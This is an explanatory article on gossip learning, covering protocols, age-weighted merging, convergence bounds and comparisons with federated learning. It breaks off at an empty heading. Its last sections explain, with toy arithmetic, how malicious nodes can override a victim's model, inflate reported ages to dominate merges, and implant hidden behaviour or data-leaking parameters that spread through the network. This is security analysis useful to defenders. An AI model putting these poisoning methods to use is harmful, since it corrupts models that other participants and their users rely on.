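# Malicious nodes, privacy leakage and convergence speed in gossip learning

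## How gossip learning trains a model without a server

Gossip learning trains a machine-learning model across many devices, such as phones or sensors, without a central server and without moving the data off the devices. Each device is a node (or peer) in a network, with private data and its own copy of the model. It trains that copy, sends it to other nodes, and merges the models it receives with its own, usually by averaging. *Gossip Learning with Linear Models on Fully Distributed Data* (Ormándi, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2011) introduced the protocol that later versions build on.

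A model is a list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. A device runs the model on an example, measures the error, computes the gradient (the direction of change that increases the error fastest) and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Repeating this over randomly chosen examples is called stochastic gradient descent. Only the device that holds an example needs access to it, because each step outputs only updated parameters. Devices can therefore pass the model to one another without sending their data.

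Federated learning, which Google introduced, uses this fact with a central server. In each round, the server sends the same model to every device, each device trains it on local data and returns the change, and the server averages the changes to update the model for the next round. *Stream Learning* (Mathieu, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calls the server "a synchronization bottleneck and a single point of failure". *Improving Gossip Learning via Limited Model Merging* (Danner, Hegedűs and Jelasity, 2023) notes that the server's cost can be prohibitive for startups and communities with few resources. In gossip learning, the nodes do the averaging among themselves.

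### From rumours to averages

The name comes from an older family of network protocols. Jelasity (2011), in *Gossip*, traces the first carefully analysed one to the Xerox Corporation, which had to keep some 300 copies of a database consistent. Emailing every update to every server scaled badly. With gossip, each server periodically contacts another server at random and passes on updates. In push gossip, a node sends its updates to a peer. In pull gossip, it requests the peer's updates, and in push-pull the two exchange updates. Pushing works well early on, when almost every node contacted still lacks the update, while pulling works well at the end, when the few nodes that missed it can request it.

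The same pattern can compute an average. Suppose every node holds a number, and whenever two nodes meet, both replace their numbers with the mean of the two. The sum over the network never changes, a property Jelasity calls mass conservation, so when all the numbers agree, they equal the true average. If a reply gets lost, one partner has changed its number and the other has not, and the sum is wrong from then on. Delay can also make the sum wrong when a third node's message arrives in the middle of an exchange.

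Work on distributed averaging goes back to the 1980s. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (Colin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic version, which Boyd and colleagues analysed in 2006. Each node holds a single number, wakes on its own clock and averages its number with that of one random neighbour. In gossip learning, each node instead holds a model's full list of parameters and trains the model between averages.

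### The original protocol

Ormándi and colleagues worked with an extreme case in which each node holds a single record, for instance one person's profile. No node can train a useful model alone, so the models have to visit the data. Every node runs the same loop:

1. Once per cycle, a fixed waiting period, the node picks a random peer and sends it the freshest model it has.
2. A node that receives a model merges it with the model that arrived just before it.
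3. The node takes one training step on the result, using its own record.
4. It stores the new model in a small cache (of ten models in the experiments), which makes this the freshest model and the next one to go out.

The exchange is a push, so the sender gets nothing back and doesn't wait for other nodes. Later versions simplify what a node has to keep track of. In *Gossip Learning as a Decentralized Alternative to Federated Learning* (Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity, 2019), a node keeps one current model, merges each arriving model into it, and then trains the result. Both forms use a pairwise merge, which combines exactly two models.

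Why should averaging two half-trained models give a better one? For linear models there is a clean answer. A linear model $w$ scores an input $x$ by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up, written $\langle w, x\rangle$. For $m$ models with average $\bar w$,

$$\langle \bar w, x\rangle = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\langle w_i, x\rangle .$$

The averaged model therefore gives the same answer as a vote among all $m$ models, with more confident models weighted more heavily. Voting among models that have seen different data is usually more accurate than using just one of them. Each merged model combines two others, which were themselves merged from two others, so the number of models contributing to it can double every cycle while the message stays the size of one model.

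The averaged model's ancestors overlap, and a network of $N$ nodes makes only $N$ independent training steps per cycle, so Ormándi and colleagues found that a true vote among $N$ independently trained models still did better. Training the average is exactly equivalent to training every model and then averaging for the simplest learning rule they considered, but not for the support vector machine they tested, because it updates differently on correctly classified and misclassified examples. For neural networks, averaging is not even equivalent to voting, though it works in practice as a heuristic. Averaging also requires every node to use the same architecture, as *Convergence Theory of Knowledge Distillation in Asynchronous P2P Gossip Learning Network* (2026) points out, because otherwise there are no matching parameters to average.

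In simulations on three classification datasets, merging made learning several orders of magnitude faster than letting each model walk the network alone. Merging two models before training on the local record worked better than training both and then merging them, although theory had seemed to favor training first. This is probably because models merged before the local step were last trained at different nodes, on different records. When the researchers dropped half of all messages, delayed the rest by up to ten cycles and let nodes come and go, learning slowed roughly in proportion but still reached the same error. They also proved that the average error along a model's history tends to zero. Convergence to the best possible model further requires that the records a model meets be a uniform random sample, which the researchers considered likely but did not prove.

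### Weighting models by age

A plain average treats a well-travelled model and a brand-new one alike. Later versions attach an age $t$ to each model, a count of the updates (or training examples) behind it, and merge models $a$ and $b$ as

$$w = \frac{t_a w_a + t_b w_b}{t_a+t_b}, \qquad t=\max(t_a,t_b).$$

When models of ages 900 and 100 are merged, the older one gets nine tenths of the weight. *PEPPER* (2022) justifies this weighting on the grounds that a model updated by more nodes contains more information. *Chisme* (2025) calls the same idea "training experience". Mathieu and colleagues apply it to slices of a model, each with its own age, so that a node can send a tenth of the parameters at a time.

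The weights become more equal as training goes on. If both models in the example receive another 100,000 updates, the weights become 0.502 and 0.498, although the gap between them is still 800 updates. Danner and colleagues responded with limited merging, in which the node keeps the older model (the one with more updates) and discards the other if their ages differ by more than a set threshold. In their simulations, this significantly sped up learning where some models collect updates in quick bursts.

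### D-PSGD, the synchronous form

Most of the theory concerns a more orderly relative. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, studied decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent, or D-PSGD. They had computing clusters in mind, with up to 112 graphics processors, and wanted to relieve the busiest machine: a central server must exchange models with all $n$ nodes in every round, a D-PSGD node only with its neighbours. In each round every node computes a gradient on its own data, waits until all the others are ready, averages its model with those of its neighbours, and applies its gradient. For node $i$ in round $k$,

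$$x_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^{(k)} - \gamma\, g_i^{(k)},$$

where $x_j$ is node $j$'s model, $g_i$ the local gradient and $\gamma$ the step size. Some descriptions put the training step before the averaging, and the convergence analysis survives the swap.

The table of weights $W$ is the gossip matrix. Entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight that node $i$ gives to node $j$'s model, and it is zero if the two are not neighbours. Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C, so that A and C never talk directly. One valid choice is

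$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose each model is a single number, with A at 0, B at 3 and C at 9. Without the training step, one merge moves them to 1, 4 and 7. The average stays at 4 because $W$ is doubly stochastic, meaning its rows and columns each sum to one. The models also move closer together, and the consensus distance, which is the average squared difference between pairs of models, falls from 42 to 18. The rate at which repeated merges shrink this distance depends on the spectral gap of $W$, which is one minus its second-largest eigenvalue magnitude.

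### Where gossip learning departs from the theory

Now let only A and B meet, and let both adopt their mean. The matrix for that single event, and the matrix for a push from A to B after which only B changes, are

$$W_{\text{swap}}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\1/2&1/2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{push}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1/2&1/2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The swap gives 1.5, 1.5 and 9, and the average is still 4. The push gives 0, 1.5 and 9, and the average drops to 3.5. The first column of the push matrix sums to 1.5 because A's model has gained influence over the network at B's expense. If every node is as likely to send as to receive, these shifts cancel in expectation, but not exactly in any one run. A node that sends more often than the others pulls the average toward its own model.

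*Asynchronous Decentralized Parallel Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides a theory of the swap. It removed the common clock from D-PSGD, so that a fast machine no longer waits for the slowest. In the resulting algorithm, AD-PSGD, each node trains continuously and from time to time averages its model with that of one random neighbour. Both partners must update in a single indivisible operation, which can cause deadlock if A waits for B, B for C and C for A. AD-PSGD prevents this by dividing the nodes into an active and a passive group and allowing exchanges only between the groups. Guaranteeing that both partners update together is much harder on the open internet, where nodes can vanish mid-exchange, and gossip learning does without that guarantee.

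| | D-PSGD | AD-PSGD | Gossip learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a node merges | Once per common round | On its own clock | When a model arrives |
| Models in a merge | Its own and all its neighbours' | Its own and one neighbour's | Its own and the one that arrived |
| Nodes that change | All | Both partners | The receiver only |
| Sums in the gossip matrix | Rows and columns to 1 | Rows and columns to 1 | Only rows to 1 |

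Many later results about speed, robustness and privacy are theorems about the first column, so they are a good guide to gossip learning but don't prove anything about it. Recent theory still often starts from that column. For example, *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) analyses a D-PSGD variant with several merges per training step. Papers also use the terms differently, which obscures the distinction. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) lists "gossip learning" as another name for decentralised learning in general and then analyses D-PSGD on a fixed graph, whereas *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* (2025) treats D-PSGD and gossip learning as separate baselines.

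### Finding peers, losing peers and uneven data

A node can only send to a random peer if it knows some addresses. Keeping a complete list is unrealistic in a large network, where a node may stay connected for a few minutes to an hour. The peer sampling service solves this by using gossip to spread addresses too. *Gossip-based Peer Sampling*, by Jelasity, Voulgaris and colleagues, describes a design in which each node keeps a short list of addresses, each with a freshness mark. The node regularly swaps part of its list with another node and can drop the stalest entries. When the learning protocol needs a peer, the service returns one from the list. A node's neighbours, the nodes it exchanges models with, may therefore change constantly, whereas most D-PSGD analyses keep them fixed.

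Churn, which means nodes joining and leaving during training, is severe on phones. Hegedűs and colleagues replayed the recorded behaviour of 1,191 smartphone users and counted a phone as online only while it was charging and had a decent connection. About 20% of the phones were online at any moment, and each online session lasted 81 minutes on average. Federated learning performed better under churn in the longer run, because a returning phone gets the newest model from the server. In gossip learning, a returning phone sends its old model to other nodes, although age weighting reduces the damage.

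Without churn, gossip learning and federated learning performed more similarly. Given equal bandwidth per node, federated learning was faster when nodes sent whole models. When nodes sent small random subsets of the parameters, gossip learning did better on two of three datasets, because it can shrink every message while the federated server still sends out the full model. These experiments used small linear models. *Practical Federated Learning without a Server* reports that federated learning converged faster and to a higher accuracy than D-PSGD on an image-recognition task with 1,000 nodes.

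Heterogeneity is the degree to which nodes' data follow different distributions. For example, one phone may hold mostly photographs of dogs and another mostly photographs of food. Hegedűs and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which each node has examples of only one class, and the task became much harder. When data are heterogeneous, local training makes the models diverge between merges. An honest node's model can also look unusual to its peers, so a defence that rejects unusual models may also reject honest ones.

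Mathieu and colleagues tested uneven data and node failure together by permanently crashing the 30 most accurate of 100 nodes partway through training. In every such test on a fully connected network, the simple rule of sending the least-trained slice of the model to a random neighbour either matched the accuracy of a more elaborate established protocol or beat it, by up to 5.5%. Unlike crashed nodes, malicious nodes can keep sending updates.

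### Curious nodes and malicious nodes

Security research distinguishes two kinds of adversary. Under the standard definitions, given in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025), a passive adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn as much as possible from the messages and the resulting model, while an active adversary may deviate from it in any way.

The passive adversary here is the curious node ("honest-but-curious" in the literature). It trains, merges and sends models correctly, so other nodes cannot detect it from its behaviour. Its operator keeps a copy of every model it receives and studies it for traces of other people's data. In federated learning, an ordinary participant sees only the average that the server sends out. In D-PSGD, as Pasquini and colleagues stress, a participant receives each neighbour's individual model in every round,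 access that only the server has in federated learning. In gossip learning, a node receives a model from whichever peer picks it, and as its neighbours change, it can collect models from a large part of the network.

The active adversary is the malicious, or Byzantine, node. It sees everything a curious node sees and can also send anything: a model trained on corrupted data, a list of numbers crafted to wreck the receiver's model or make the receiver's next message more revealing, or different models to different peers. Without a server, nobody can compare those messages. The node can also ignore the limit of one message per cycle, because only the code on its own device enforces it.

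Age weighting gives a malicious node another way to influence its peers' models. The sender reports the age of its own model, and the merge rules above don't verify it. If a malicious node reports an age of a billion, its model gets practically all the weight in the merge. Under limited merging, the receiver discards its own model entirely. The merged model inherits the larger of the two ages, so the honest receiver then sends the bad model to its own peers with the inflated age.

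## How quickly merging spreads what nodes have learned

A merge passes on part of what the sender has learned, or part of the damage if the sender is malicious. How fast this influence spreads through the network depends largely on which nodes exchange models. We can isolate this effect by assuming that the nodes stop training and only merge, and that each model is a single number. In a real model, the same happens to each parameter separately.

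### Why disagreement shrinks geometrically

In the earlier example of three nodes in a line, A–B–C, the values were 1, 4 and 7 after one merge. The next merge moves them to 2, 4 and 6, and the one after that to 2.67, 4 and 5.33. Each merge leaves B at the average of 4 and shrinks the distance of A and C from that average to two thirds of what it was. This pattern of differences from the average, with A below, B at zero and C equally far above, is an eigenvector of the gossip matrix, and the factor 2/3 is its eigenvalue.

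With $n$ nodes, any set of starting values is the average plus a mixture of $n-1$ such patterns, and every merge multiplies each pattern by its own eigenvalue. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue magnitude fades slowest and soon makes up nearly all of the remaining disagreement. For a symmetric, doubly stochastic gossip matrix with spectral gap $p$, the disagreement after $k$ rounds therefore satisfies

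$$\|x^{(k)}-\bar x\| \;\le\; (1-p)^k\,\|x^{(0)}-\bar x\| ,$$

where $\|x-\bar x\|$ is the distance between the nodes' values and their average. (The consensus distance is proportional to its square.) Cutting disagreement a hundredfold takes at most $\ln 100/(-\ln(1-p))$ rounds, which is roughly $4.6/p$ when the gap is small.

In a network of 100 nodes, let each node give equal weight to its own model and to each neighbour's. On a ring, where every node has two neighbours, the eigenvalues are $(1+2\cos(2\pi k/100))/3$ for $k=0,\dots,99$. The largest below 1 is 0.9987, so the spectral gap is 0.0013 and reducing the disagreement between models a hundredfold takes about 3,500 rounds. On a 10-by-10 torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up so that every node has four neighbours, the corresponding eigenvalue is $(3+2\cos(2\pi/10))/5 = 0.924$, and the same reduction takes 58 rounds. If every node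 exchanges models with every other, they all compute the exact average in one round.

Averaging is slow on a ring because the differences that take longest to remove are gradual, with values high on one side of the ring and low on the other. Neighbours then hold nearly the same value, so averaging them changes little. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the rounds a ring needs and doubles those a torus needs.

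### Random pairwise merges

Gossip learning has no common rounds, so a better model for it is a series of single merges between random nodes. Let $V=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2$ be the squared disagreement. When nodes $i$ and $j$ both adopt their mean, $V$ falls by $(x_i-x_j)^2/2$. Averaged over all possible pairs, $(x_i-x_j)^2$ equals $2V/(n-1)$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{new}}] = V-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2V}{n-1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n-1}\right)V .$$

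For 100 nodes, the factor is 98/99. Reducing disagreement by a factor of 100 reduces its square by a factor of 10,000, which takes $\ln 10{,}000/\ln(99/98)\approx 907$ merges. Each merge involves two nodes, so each node takes part in about 18 merges on average.

In *Randomized Gossip Algorithms* (2006), Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues proved the general version, in which nodes can contact only their neighbours, with any fixed probabilities. Each merge then multiplies the expected squared disagreement by at most the second-largest eigenvalue of the average merge matrix. They also showed how nodes can tune their contact probabilities to average nearly as fast as possible, using only local communication.

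In gossip learning, a push changes only the receiver. The same calculation gives a factor of $1-\frac{n+1}{2n(n-1)}$ per push, or about 1,801 pushes for 100 nodes. That is twice as many merges as with swaps, but the traffic is the same because a push needs one message and a swap needs two. But pushes also move the average. With 100 nodes, the nodes typically settle on a value that differs from the original average by about a tenth of the initial spread.

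| 100 nodes | Spectral gap | Needed to cut disagreement a hundredfold | Messages sent per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.0013 | 3,500 rounds | 7,000 |
| 10-by-10 torus | 0.076 | 58 rounds | 232 |
| Fully connected | 1 | 1 round | 99 |
| Random pairs, both nodes change | – | 907 merges | 18 |
| Random pairs, only the receiver changes | – | 1,801 merges | 18 |

Pairing nodes at random takes so few messages because the two nodes usually still differ in what they have learned. This assumes that any node can reach any other, which peer sampling makes approximately true on an open network.

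### What slow agreement costs in learning

Nodes can agree perfectly on a bad model. What matters for training is how much their disagreement holds back the search for a good one, and the standard convergence bound for D-PSGD answers this. De Vos, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic Learning*, give it for smooth losses that may have many local minima, as those of neural networks do. The bound limits the average squared size of the gradient over $T$ rounds, which approaches zero as training settles. Up to constant factors, it is

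$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta_0\sigma^2}{nT}}}_{\text{sampling noise}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sqrt[3]{\frac{L^2\Delta_0^2\,(p\,\sigma^2+H^2)}{p^2\,T^2}}}_{\text{disagreement}}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{L\Delta_0}{p\,T}}_{\text{start-up}} .$$

Here $L$ limits how sharply the gradient can change, $\Delta_0$ is how far the initial loss is above the minimum, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise from training on random examples. $H^2$ measures heterogeneity as the average squared difference between one node's gradient and the gradient over all nodes' data.

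The sampling-noise term contains neither the gap nor heterogeneity. It shrinks as nodes join, so with four times as many nodes it reaches a given level in a quarter of the rounds. The start-up term depends on the graph but not on how the data differ. Only the disagreement term depends on both the graph and heterogeneity. Heterogeneity increases this term most on a badly connected graph, because the bound divides $H^2$ by $p^2$ but $\sigma^2$ only by $p$. After the cube root, the contribution of heterogeneity is about 15 times as large on the 100-node ring as on the torus.

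The noise term shrinks most slowly as $T$ grows, so in a long enough run the graph stops affecting convergence speed. De Vos and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of $n^3/p^2$ rounds when all nodes have similar data and $n^3/p^4$ when they don't. For a ring with heterogeneous data, the number of rounds grows as $n^{11}$, so doubling the ring multiplies it by about 2,000. Doubling a random graph whose gap stays constant as the network grows multiplies it by 8. These figures come from worst-case upper bounds, so they are a better guide to how the number of rounds scales than to how long a real training run takes.

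The bound covers synchronous rounds and doubly stochastic matrices. De Vos and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet proved that gossip learning converges on losses of this kind. *On the Convergence of Gossip Learning in the Presence of Node Inaccessibility* (2024) presented the first theoretical analysis to include nodes that drop out. It shows that one cause of slower convergence is the outdated models these nodes bring back.

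### When the network and the data are related

Security rules, privacy or cost may restrict a device to a few fixed contacts. In *Gossip Learning*, Giaretta and Girdzijauskas (2019) simulated the original protocol under such restrictions, using support vector machines and linear regression. Nodes in a random graph learned as fast as nodes in a fully connected network. Learning took 100 times as many iterations in a tree, which has only one route between any two nodes, and was also slow in rings. Given enough time, every network reached the same accuracy. It also made no difference whether all nodes held the same number of examples or a few nodes held most of them.

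Serious errors appeared when a node's data were related to its place in the network. Giaretta and Girdzijauskas built a dataset from one period of a cosine wave to make these errors visible. A rising line fits the left half, a falling line fits the right half, and the best single line for both is flat. The tilt of the learned line therefore shows which nodes' data dominate.

In one test, nodes with similar data formed tight communities with few links between them. Each community's models drifted toward that community's own solution for about 100 iterations before they turned toward the joint one. The number of links between communities barely affected when this happened, because the timing depended on the training step size, which shrinks as a model ages. Early on, large local steps quickly erase whatever an outside model contributes. Later, the steps are so small that even rare merges between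 communities bring the models together. When the researchers stopped the step size from shrinking after iteration 100, the communities' models never converged on a joint solution. The researchers found no way to fix the slow start.

Networks with a few highly connected hubs produced wrong models. In the original protocol, a node merges only the last two models it has received. A hub receives many models per cycle and discards most of them, while its own models go mainly to nodes that receive few and discard almost none. The learned model therefore drifts toward the hubs' data. One fix makes a node less likely to send to better-connected peers and has it train again on its own data instead. This removed most of the bias but made models diverge more at first, and it risks overfitting them to local data. Pass-through gossiping worked better. A hub that receives a model from a node with fewer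 neighbours often stores it without merging or training, and later forwards it unchanged. Both fixes require nodes to know how many neighbours their peers have, and a malicious node could misreport its number.

Device speed caused a similar bias. Random differences in speed did no harm, but when all the nodes with right-half data were faster, the model drifted toward their solution. Giaretta and Girdzijauskas corrected this by having each node keep the latest model from every neighbour and merge a randomly chosen one each time it is due to send, so that sending more often no longer gives a node more influence. However, each node has to store one model per neighbour, and its neighbours have to stay fixed, which rules out ordinary peer sampling.

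### Gossip against federated learning

In the equal-bandwidth comparison by Hegedűs and colleagues, gossip learning caught up with federated learning by sending small parts of models, although federated learning should be faster because a server averages all the updates of a round at once. The results were practically the same with 100 nodes as with 1,000. The comparison favoured federated learning by giving the simulated server unlimited bandwidth, but favoured gossip by weighting a device's downloads and uploads equally. *Decentralized learning works* (Hegedűs, Danner and Jelasity, 2021), a broader follow-up with bursty traffic and more compression options, found the best gossip variants comparable overall to the best federated ones.

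Neural networks add a problem unrelated to the graph. Their parameters start as random numbers, and the variance of those numbers has to be right for gradients to pass through the layers. If nodes draw their starting values independently, averaging removes much of this variance. *Vanishing Variance Problem in Fully Decentralized Neural-Network Systems* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2024) simulated 50 nodes, each with eight neighbours, training a small image classifier on handwritten digits. Each node gave half the weight to its own model and half to the average of its neighbours' models. For independent starting values, one such merge leaves only $\tfrac14+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18 \approx 28\%$ of the variance. In the simulation, accuracy stayed flat for a while before it rose.

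Tian and colleagues removed the plateau by rescaling the parameters after each merge to restore their original variance, and gossip learning then converged about as efficiently as federated learning. Federated learning avoids the problem because its server sends every device the same starting model. Sending a random part of the parameters also shortened the plateau, but the setting that worked best with evenly distributed data worked worst with uneven data. In their 2019 comparison, Hegedűs and colleagues started every linear model at zero, so vanishing variance cannot explain why sending only part of the parameters helped there.

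In *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification*, Ozturk, Atli and colleagues (2026) found only small differences between federated learning, gossip learning and a hybrid of the two. They divided 277,524 breast-tissue image patches among six nodes and trained a cancer classifier for at most five rounds. They scored each method by the chance that its model ranks a random cancerous patch above a random healthy one. Federated learning scored 0.880, fully connected gossip 0.875, and the hybrid, in which a server periodically averages the gossiping nodes' models, 0.881. Repeating the experiment with different patients changed the scores by about as much as the methods differed.

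Fully connected gossip needed 30 model transmissions per round. The ring needed 12, the same as a server that sends six models and receives six, but the ring's results were sensitive to the step size and the merge weights. Five rounds is also very short for a ring, because even with only six nodes and equal weights, merging alone would take about 11 rounds to cut disagreement between nodes a hundredfold.

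In *The Upsides of Turbulence: Baselining Gossip Learning in Dynamic Settings*, Di Maio, Aghaei Dinani and Rizzo (2023) found that gossip learning among moving devices achieved accuracy and convergence speed comparable to federated learning across a wide range of movement patterns, even when nodes met rarely. Movement probably helps because it keeps changing which nodes can exchange models.

### Denser graphs and extra merges

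The most direct way to speed up gossip is to add links. De Vos and colleagues compared a fully connected network with a fixed random graph in which every node had seven neighbours, using image-recognition experiments with 96 nodes. The full network reached 68.7% accuracy and the sparse one 64.3%. The full network needed about a third as many rounds to match the sparse network's best result. But each node sent 95 models per round instead of seven, so the traffic to reach that result rose from 7.0 to 30.5 GiB per node. Extra links also send each node's model to more nodes, which matters for privacy.

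Nodes can instead merge several times between training steps. Merging $k$ times reduces disagreement to at most $(1-p)^k$ of its previous level and takes $k$ times as many messages. The benefit depends on the graph. Ten merges remove at least 55% of the disagreement on the 100-node torus, but may remove as little as 1.3% on the ring. On graphs as poorly connected as the ring, changing the links is a better use of bandwidth than repeating the merge.

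Merging models that have already arrived requires no extra communication. Mathieu and colleagues compared nodes that process one waiting message per round with nodes that merge everything in the queue before training once. Merging the whole queue made no difference when data was evenly distributed. With very uneven data, it raised accuracy by about ten percentage points for an established protocol that sends messages in bursts, because they no longer piled up.

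### New random peers every round

On a fixed graph, a model has to travel one link at a time over the same links, and the graph may happen to have very few links between its two halves. Epidemic Learning redraws the links in every round. After a training step, each node sends its model to $s$ random nodes and averages the models it receives with its own. De Vos and colleagues tested two versions with $s=7$ on unevenly distributed images. In EL-Oracle, a coordinator draws a balanced graph, so every node sends and receives exactly seven models. In EL-Local, each node picks its own recipients without a coordinator.

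| 96 nodes, CIFAR-10 images | Best accuracy | Traffic per node to reach 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 68.7% | 30.5 GiB |
| Fixed random graph, 7 neighbours | 64.3% | 7.0 GiB |
| EL-Oracle, 7 new neighbours per round | 66.6% | 4.1 GiB |
| EL-Local, 7 random recipients per round | 66.1% | 4.4 GiB |

Changing the neighbours thus recovered about half of the accuracy gap to the full network while using less traffic than the fixed graph. In theory, it also shortens the wait before the graph stops affecting convergence to the order of $n^3/s^2$ rounds, even with heterogeneous data. EL-Local has a slightly worse bound because it preserves the average only in expectation, as pushes in gossip learning do. This adds a heterogeneity term to the sampling noise, which shrinks as $s$ grows.

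Raising $s$ speeds up learning per round but uses more bandwidth. After 3,000 rounds, EL-Oracle had used 4.3 GiB per node with $s=4$ and 15.1 GiB with $s=14$. De Vos and colleagues recommend large values only inside data centres. Uneven load is less of a concern. In a simulated network of 10,000 nodes that each sent 13 models, nodes received fewer than 22 in 99% of rounds. Access to random peers from the whole network is harder to provide. The experiments gave every node a complete list of peers, but an open network needs peer sampling. Defences that clip models or let nodes choose which peers to pull from lose some of the speed.

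Gossip learning already has much of this advantage because its nodes contact random peers. It resembles EL-Local with $s=1$, but De Vos and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it because gossip learning has no rounds, weights models by age and merges each arriving model separately.

### Forwarding models sooner

In ordinary gossip learning, a model that arrives at a node waits half a cycle on average before the node sends it on. In the smartphone simulations by Danner and colleagues, a cycle lasted 86 seconds and a transfer took about one second, so models spent nearly all their time waiting.

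Token-based flow control shortens the wait before a node forwards a model, without raising the average bandwidth. A node earns one token per cycle and can save up to 20. When a model arrives, the node merges it, trains it and may spend tokens to forward it at once, sometimes to several peers. If a node has saved many tokens, too few models are probably circulating, so it becomes more likely to send a model without waiting for one to arrive. A few models then move rapidly from node to node and collect updates much faster than the rest.

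Averaging with a slow model would erase about half of a fast model's recent progress. Limited merging prevents this by keeping the fast model unchanged. The token protocol used an age threshold of 20 or 40 updates. On all three datasets, tokens combined with limited merging beat every other variant by a large margin, with and without churn.

These gains depend on spare capacity for bursts. The simulation assumed that nodes transmit during only 1% of their online time, and a phone whose connection is already busy cannot forward a model immediately. The threshold also needs tuning and must be higher if nodes hold more than one example each, because models then age faster. The experiments used small linear models with one example per node, so it is unclear how well discarding a whole model works for neural networks with larger local datasets.

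### Sending parts of models

Sending slices of a model lets nodes send smaller messages more often, but each merge then updates only one slice. Danner and colleagues found that under limited merging, sending slices mostly did worse than sending whole models at equal bandwidth. How well slicing works therefore depends on the merge rule and, according to Mathieu and colleagues, on which slice a node sends.

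The simulated nodes trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on phone-sensor data. When the data were evenly distributed, sending a random slice worked as well as any other method, and accuracy levelled off around 88%. When the data were very uneven, sending the least-trained slice beat an established token-based protocol by 12 percentage points on the digits and 14 on the sensor data. Random slices also beat that protocol, which suggests that its tokens were balancing the wrong quantity. On the sensor data, sending the most-trained slice ended 32 points behind sending the least-trained one, because the same slices kept being sent and trained while the others stagnated.

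The least-trained rule uses only a node's own record of how often it has updated each slice, so it needs no tokens or information from neighbours. But its advantage in the crash tests disappeared on a sparser network. In a test with 20 fixed neighbours per node, very uneven data and a crash of the 30 most accurate nodes, random slices did better than the rule by 7 to 8 points and the token protocol by 3 to 6. Mathieu and colleagues have no convergence proof for the rule. They also ran the token protocol in synchronous rounds with a cap on its bursts, although its designers built it for asynchronous networks.

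## How malicious nodes corrupt the models they are merged with

Suppose a victim's model is the single number 1 and an attacker controlling a malicious node wants to change it to 10. In a pairwise merge with equal weights, the malicious node sends 19, because the average of 1 and 19 is 10. The same arithmetic works for every parameter of a real model. The attacker only needs to know the victim's current model and the merge rule.

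### Overriding a victim's model

Pasquini and colleagues extended this trick to D-PSGD, where a victim averages several models at once, and named it the state-override attack. Suppose the victim gives equal weight to $m$ models: its own, those of its honest neighbours and the attacker's. The attacker can leave it with any model $\tilde x$ by sending

$$x_{\text{attack}} = m\,\tilde x-\sum_{u\neq\text{attacker}} x_u ,$$

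where the sum covers the other $m-1$ models. If the victim holds 1, two honest neighbours send 2 and 3, and the attacker wants 10, it sends $4\cdot 10-6=34$. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 34 is 10. The honest models cancel out, so more honest neighbours don't protect the victim if the attacker can see all their models.

To see the models that the victim's other neighbours send, the attacker must be a neighbour of the victim and of all those neighbours. It must also send its own model last in the round, after the others' models have arrived. If a schedule prevents this, the attacker can use the models from the previous round. In a test on a small network, this still gave the attacker at least 98.7% control over the victim's model, and nearly full control by the end of training. An attacker connected to every node can override all their models in the same round by sending each node a different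 model. It can install random parameters, hidden behaviour, or parameters that make the victim's next message reveal its training data.

In gossip learning, nodes send to random peers at their own pace, so an attacker seldom has the victim's latest model, but it may not need it. In the original protocol, an attacker that sends two models in a row supplies both halves of the next merge, and the victim contributes only the training step that follows. In later versions, the victim's current model takes part in every merge. Three copies of the attacker's model in a row then reduce the weight of the victim's model to one eighth, given equal weights and no training in between. With age weighting, the attacker can achieve the same reduction with one message that reports a falsely high age.

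### How honest nodes pass the damage on

A value of 34 stands out among 1, 2 and 3, so a node could refuse models of unusual size. Pasquini and colleagues point out that if all models have a limited size, each of the $m$ models in a merge controls at most $1/m$ of the result. This limit is a fifth on a torus, where a node merges its own model with four others, and a hundredth in federated learning with 100 nodes. A sparse graph reduces traffic but gives each malicious neighbour more influence over its victim.

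The victim then trains the merged model and sends it on, so nodes that never contact the attacker also receive part of the damage, though each merge dilutes it. In a chain of five nodes, an update from one end reaches the other after four merges with a weight of $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{54}$.

Dilution makes a single bad message fairly harmless at a distance, but a malicious node can send a new one every round. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, describe how the damage accumulates. Let $\Delta_i$ be the distance between node $i$'s model and the model it would have had without an attack. If every malicious node adds a perturbation of size $\alpha$ in the same direction to each model it sends, then

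$$\Delta^{(t+1)} = W\Delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,W\mathbf 1_B ,$$

where $W$ is the gossip matrix and $\mathbf 1_B$ is 1 for malicious nodes and 0 for honest ones. The first term is old damage that nodes pass on, and the second is new damage. When the columns of $W$ sum to one, the average damage grows by $\alpha$ times the malicious share of nodes in every round. With 5 malicious nodes among 50, it reaches $3\alpha$ after 30 rounds. This calculation leaves out local training, which can undo some of the damage. On a ring with one malicious node, for example, a backdoor survived for only a few hops.

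### Corrupted data and crafted models

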